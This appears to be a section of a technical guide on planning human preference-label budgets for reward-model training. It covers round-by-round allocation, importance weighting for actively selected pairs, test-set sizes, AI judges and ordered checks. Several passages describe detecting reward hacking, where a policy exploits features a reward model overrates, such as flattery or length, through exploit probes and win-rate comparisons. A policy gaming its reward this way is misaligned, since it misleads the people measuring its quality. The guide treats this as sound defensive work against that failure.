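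A team can test whether labelers prefer answers with false claims because they can't check the facts. It would take pairs in which one answer contains a false claim and have each pair judged twice, once under normal conditions and once by people with the time and sources to check. If the first group chose the false answer 60% of the time and the second group 30% of the time, 100 pairs would be enough to show the difference. The team would then have to change how people judge such answers before buying more labels on them.

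## A worked budget and the checks to run on it

This plan is for a team that trains a reward model and starts with no comparisons in its domain. The team buys labels in four rounds and keeps 1,000 for a final test.

| Round | Random on-policy pairs | Picked by a rule | Exploit probes | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,900 | 0 | 500 | 600 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
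| 3 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| After training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,400 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,600 | 20,000 |

For the picked pairs, the team samples sixteen responses to each prompt from the policy and takes the two on which an ensemble of small heads disagrees most, with at most one pair per prompt. The probes in round 1 test features the team already suspects, such as flattery, by putting the feature in one response of each pair. Later probes come from a search for responses that the reward model may overrate.

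The 1,000 testing labels in each of rounds 2 to 4 include 400 random on-policy pairs that never enter training. Another 400 are head-to-head pairs comparing the current policy with the last one people labeled. The other 200 are second opinions on pairs already judged. Round 1 needs no head-to-head pairs because there is no earlier policy. Head-to-head pairs can join the training data after testing, so only 2,600 labels are never used for training.

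| Choice | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Four rounds | A second collection captured about half the gain from constant labeling, and gains flattened after three rounds in small models | Evidence for several rounds, judgment for four |
| 3,900 random pairs in round 1 | No reward model exists yet to guide a rule, and Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 labels | Evidence for a minimum, judgment for the rest |
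| More random than picked pairs | Random on-policy pairs often matched or beat picked ones | Evidence for the direction, judgment for the ratio |
| 1,500 picked pairs in round 2 | A bad rule would waste at most 7.5% of the budget before the team could drop it | Judgment |
| 500 probes per round | The search covers 500 prompts with 64 responses each | Calculation, with exploit rates that nobody knows in advance |
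| 400 held-back pairs | They can reveal drops as large as the 11 to 17 points at Meta | Evidence and arithmetic |
| 1,000 final pairs | They can detect a 55% win rate | Arithmetic |
| 200 second opinions | They show large changes in agreement | Judgment |

### Why picked labels misstate accuracy

It is tempting to measure the reward model's accuracy on the picked pairs too, since the team has already paid for them. This can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a pool of 10,000 pairs contains 8,000 clear ones and 2,000 close ones, and a rule requests 1,000 labels, mostly on close pairs:

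| Kind of pair | In the pool | Reward model's accuracy | Labels requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,000 | 75% | 250 |
| Close | 2,000 | 50% | 750 |

The reward model is right on 70% of the pool but only 56% of the labeled pairs, because the selection rule favors unclear pairs. The team might mistake this 14-point gap for a drop in accuracy caused by policy drift. A rule that favors clear pairs would make the reward model look too accurate instead.

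Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, correct this bias by weighting each label by $1/p$, where $p$ is the chance that the rule requested it. With $c_i = 1$ if the reward model ranks pair $i$ correctly and $Q_i = 1$ if the team requested its label, the estimated accuracy is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{Q_i}{p_i}\, c_i$$

Each $Q_i/p_i$ averages 1, so the estimate is right on average. In the example, a clear pair has a 1 in 32 chance of being selected and a weight of 32, while a close pair has a weight of about 2.7. The weighted accuracy is 70%.

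That formula suits pairs that arrive one at a time. When a rule picks one pair after another from a fixed pool, each pick changes the chances for the rest. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. Suppose the team labels $M$ of $N$ pairs. Let $\rho_m$ be the chance of the $m$-th pick under random selection from the remaining pairs, divided by its chance under the rule. That pick's weight is

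$$v_m = (1 - s_m) + s_m\,\rho_m, \qquad s_m = \frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

With 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000 pairs, the first pair picked gets a weight of 0.4 if it was three times as likely to be chosen as under random selection. If every remaining pair is equally likely to be chosen at each step, all the weights are 1.

Neither formula works if some pairs have no chance of selection, as when a rule always takes the pairs with the most disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making a small share of the picks at random. If that share is 10%, a pair the rule would have skipped gets a weight of about 9 in this example, so a few such pairs can dominate the estimate.

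Weighting removes the bias but not this noise. In the example, the weighted estimate has a 95% margin of error of ±4.4 points, about what 430 random pairs would give.

Active testing is meant to do better by choosing pairs specifically for measurement. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) needed about a quarter to a half as many labels as random testing on standard image-classification tasks. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% on text classification.

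Active testing probably gains much less on human comparisons. It works best when a few identifiable inputs account for most of the errors, but a reward model with 70% accuracy makes errors on every kind of pair. In the example, even the best split of 1,000 labels between clear and close pairs would reduce the variance by only 5% relative to random testing. Berrada and colleagues also traced a clear failure of their method to a dataset with many wrong labels, which suggests it may also do poorly on comparisons where people often disagree. The plan therefore uses random test pairs.

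Weights may not help in training either. Farquhar and colleagues found that they improved linear regression but didn't improve small neural networks, and often made them slightly worse. Overfitting makes the training loss look too low and hard examples make it look too high, so the two errors partly cancel. The team should use the weights for measurement and train on the picked pairs without them.

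### How many test pairs are enough

For an accuracy of $a$ measured on a random sample of $n$ pairs, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. Testing whether people prefer one of two policies needs a different calculation. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the number of judgments needed as about $2.63/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance of the win rate from 50%, for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

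| Test pairs | Margin at 70% accuracy | Smallest win rate reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7.3 points | 63% |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 58% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 55% |

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had people compare a model's responses to 150 prompts from before and after training. A check of that size would therefore miss many real improvements. Detecting a 56% win rate takes about 730 judgments, not counting ties. If 400 head-to-head pairs show no clear winner, the policies may still differ.

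Lee also proves that when the difference between two models is spread over many kinds of prompt, no way of dividing the judgments among them does much better than sampling in proportion. This is another reason to draw test prompts at random. None of the test prompts should appear in the training data.

### Letting an AI judge label some of the pairs

An AI label costs less than a cent, so a team could have an AI judge label everything and ask people only where the judge is likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in four steps:

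1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following written criteria.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. Pairs on which it barely supports or contradicts GPT-4o's label are the suspects.
3. People judge some of the suspects. The method reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, without asking anyone.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, with each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

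They trained policies with DPO on the resulting labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare those policies with the starting model. In the two middle rows of the table, people supplied 6% of the labels for Anthropic's comparisons and 7% for Reddit summaries.

| Source of labels | Win rate, Anthropic's comparisons | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with people labeling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
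| AI, with people labeling suspects | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which comparisons people label clearly beat picking them at random, but the experiment made the task too easy. The "human" labels came from existing datasets, and Xu and colleagues had first used a reward model to reverse 25% of them in one dataset and 20% in the other, which left labels that a reward model could learn well. Fresh labels from real people would be noisier, especially on the suspect comparisons. Even 6% of 161,000 comparisons is about 9,700 labels, nearly half the example budget.

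A team might prefer a guaranteed limit on labeling errors. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends uncertain cases to people and sets the thresholds using a random sample of human labels. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced labeling costs by 79% while keeping errors below 5%. Preferences have no answer key, so the same limit would save less. If two people agree on only 72.6% of pairs, as InstructGPT's labelers did, even a perfect judge would have to leave at least a third of the pairs to people to keep disagreement with individual human labels below 5%.

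Some pairs may be better left out. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained policies on reasoning problems, using the policy's own majority answers as labels. These labels became less accurate during training, and performance eventually collapsed. Supplying correct answers to randomly chosen problems didn't prevent this. Their method keeps the labels that look reliable, requests answers where a correction should matter most, and drops the other problems. With answers to 20% of the problems, it came much closer to the performance of fully supervised training.

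AI judgments can also be used to set how many people label each pair. In *CropReward* (2026), a project on image cropping, the votes of five AI models determine the number of human annotators for each of about 107,000 pairs, and people give all the final labels. In the example budget, one person could judge each pair the AI models agree on, and three could judge each pair they disagree on. If the models disagree on 30% of pairs, 20,000 labels would cover 12,500 pairs.

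Before relying on an AI judge, the team can test it on the 400 held-back pairs, which needs no extra human labels. If it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, it can label the clearer random pairs in the next round. Giving the judge examples should help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives its AI judges up to eight labeled pairs, along with the human labelers' guidelines. People should still label every test pair and every exploit probe, because a judge may share the reward model's mistakes.

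### Adapting the plan

| Situation | Random | Picked | Judged again | Probes | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 9,400 | 4,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 4,600 |
| DPO | 11,900 | 1,500 | 0 | 2,000 | 4,600 |
| Weak reward model after round 1 | 10,900 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,000 | 4,600 |
| New guidelines after round 2 | 9,400 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,600 |

All the changes in the table are judgment calls. With DPO, the team picks pairs only in round 2 and returns to random pairs unless that trial shows a gain, because random on-policy pairs have been hard to beat with DPO. The selection rule should also change to favor pairs with a large reward-model gap that the policy hasn't learned yet. The team still needs a reward model to apply this rule and to search for exploits.

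If the reward model is barely better than chance on round 1's held-back pairs, its uncertainty is a poor guide to which pairs to label, so the team buys only random pairs and probes for training in round 2 and starts picking pairs in round 3. The team should also train one reward model on half the labels and another on all of them. If the second is clearly more accurate, more labels will help. If they are about equal, a larger reward model is probably a better use of the budget.

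Suppose the team changes the guidelines after round 2 so that labelers no longer reward length. The team first has people judge round 2's 400 held-back pairs again, which shows how many labels have changed and provides a test set that follows the new guidelines. An AI judge then labels each of the 8,400 random, picked and probe pairs bought so far twice, once under each version of the guidelines, which costs less than $170. Where its verdict changes, the human label is likely to be out of date. People judge up to 1,600 of these pairs again, and the team drops the old labels on the rest of them.

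### The checks, in order

Each round should begin with the 800 test pairs so that the results of the first three checks can still change the rest of the order.

1. Measure on-policy accuracy by having the current reward model rank the 400 held-back pairs from the new policy. The sign of failure is a drop of more than 6 points from the previous round's held-back pairs, since a smaller one could be chance. If retraining doesn't restore accuracy on the same pairs, the new responses may just be closer in quality.

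2. Compare the reward model's predictions with the human win rate on the 400 head-to-head pairs. The prediction should be the average probability that the new policy's response wins. Counting how often it scores higher would exaggerate the gap, because a response with a narrow lead still loses many comparisons. A predicted win rate more than 5 points above the human one suggests reward hacking. The team should then go back to an earlier checkpoint and move some random pairs to probes.

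3. Run general benchmarks and track response length, neither of which needs labels. A fall larger than the usual difference between repeated runs is a sign of failure, even if the win rate is rising, as it was in Oh and colleagues' collapsed run.

4. Look for duplicated queries before sending out the picked pairs. The batch fails if a prompt appears twice, or if near-identical prompts are much more common than in a random batch of the same size.

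5. Check labeler agreement with the 200 second opinions, half on random pairs and half on picked ones. Agreement near 50% on the picked pairs means that the rule is buying coin tosses. Falling agreement on random pairs points to tired labelers, unclear guidelines or closer responses. With 100 pairs of each kind, the margin is about 9 points, so small changes mean little until the team has pooled several rounds.

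6. Run a parallel arm with random selection in round 2. Two reward models train on the same labels from round 1 and the same probes, but one also gets the 1,500 picked pairs and the other gets 1,500 random ones. The rule fails if its reward model is no more accurate on the held-back pairs. If the two models rank 15% of those 400 pairs differently, a lead of less than about 4 points could be chance, so this test will miss a modest benefit. The team should still go back to random pairs if it sees no gain, because they are simpler to collect and can be used to measure accuracy without weights.
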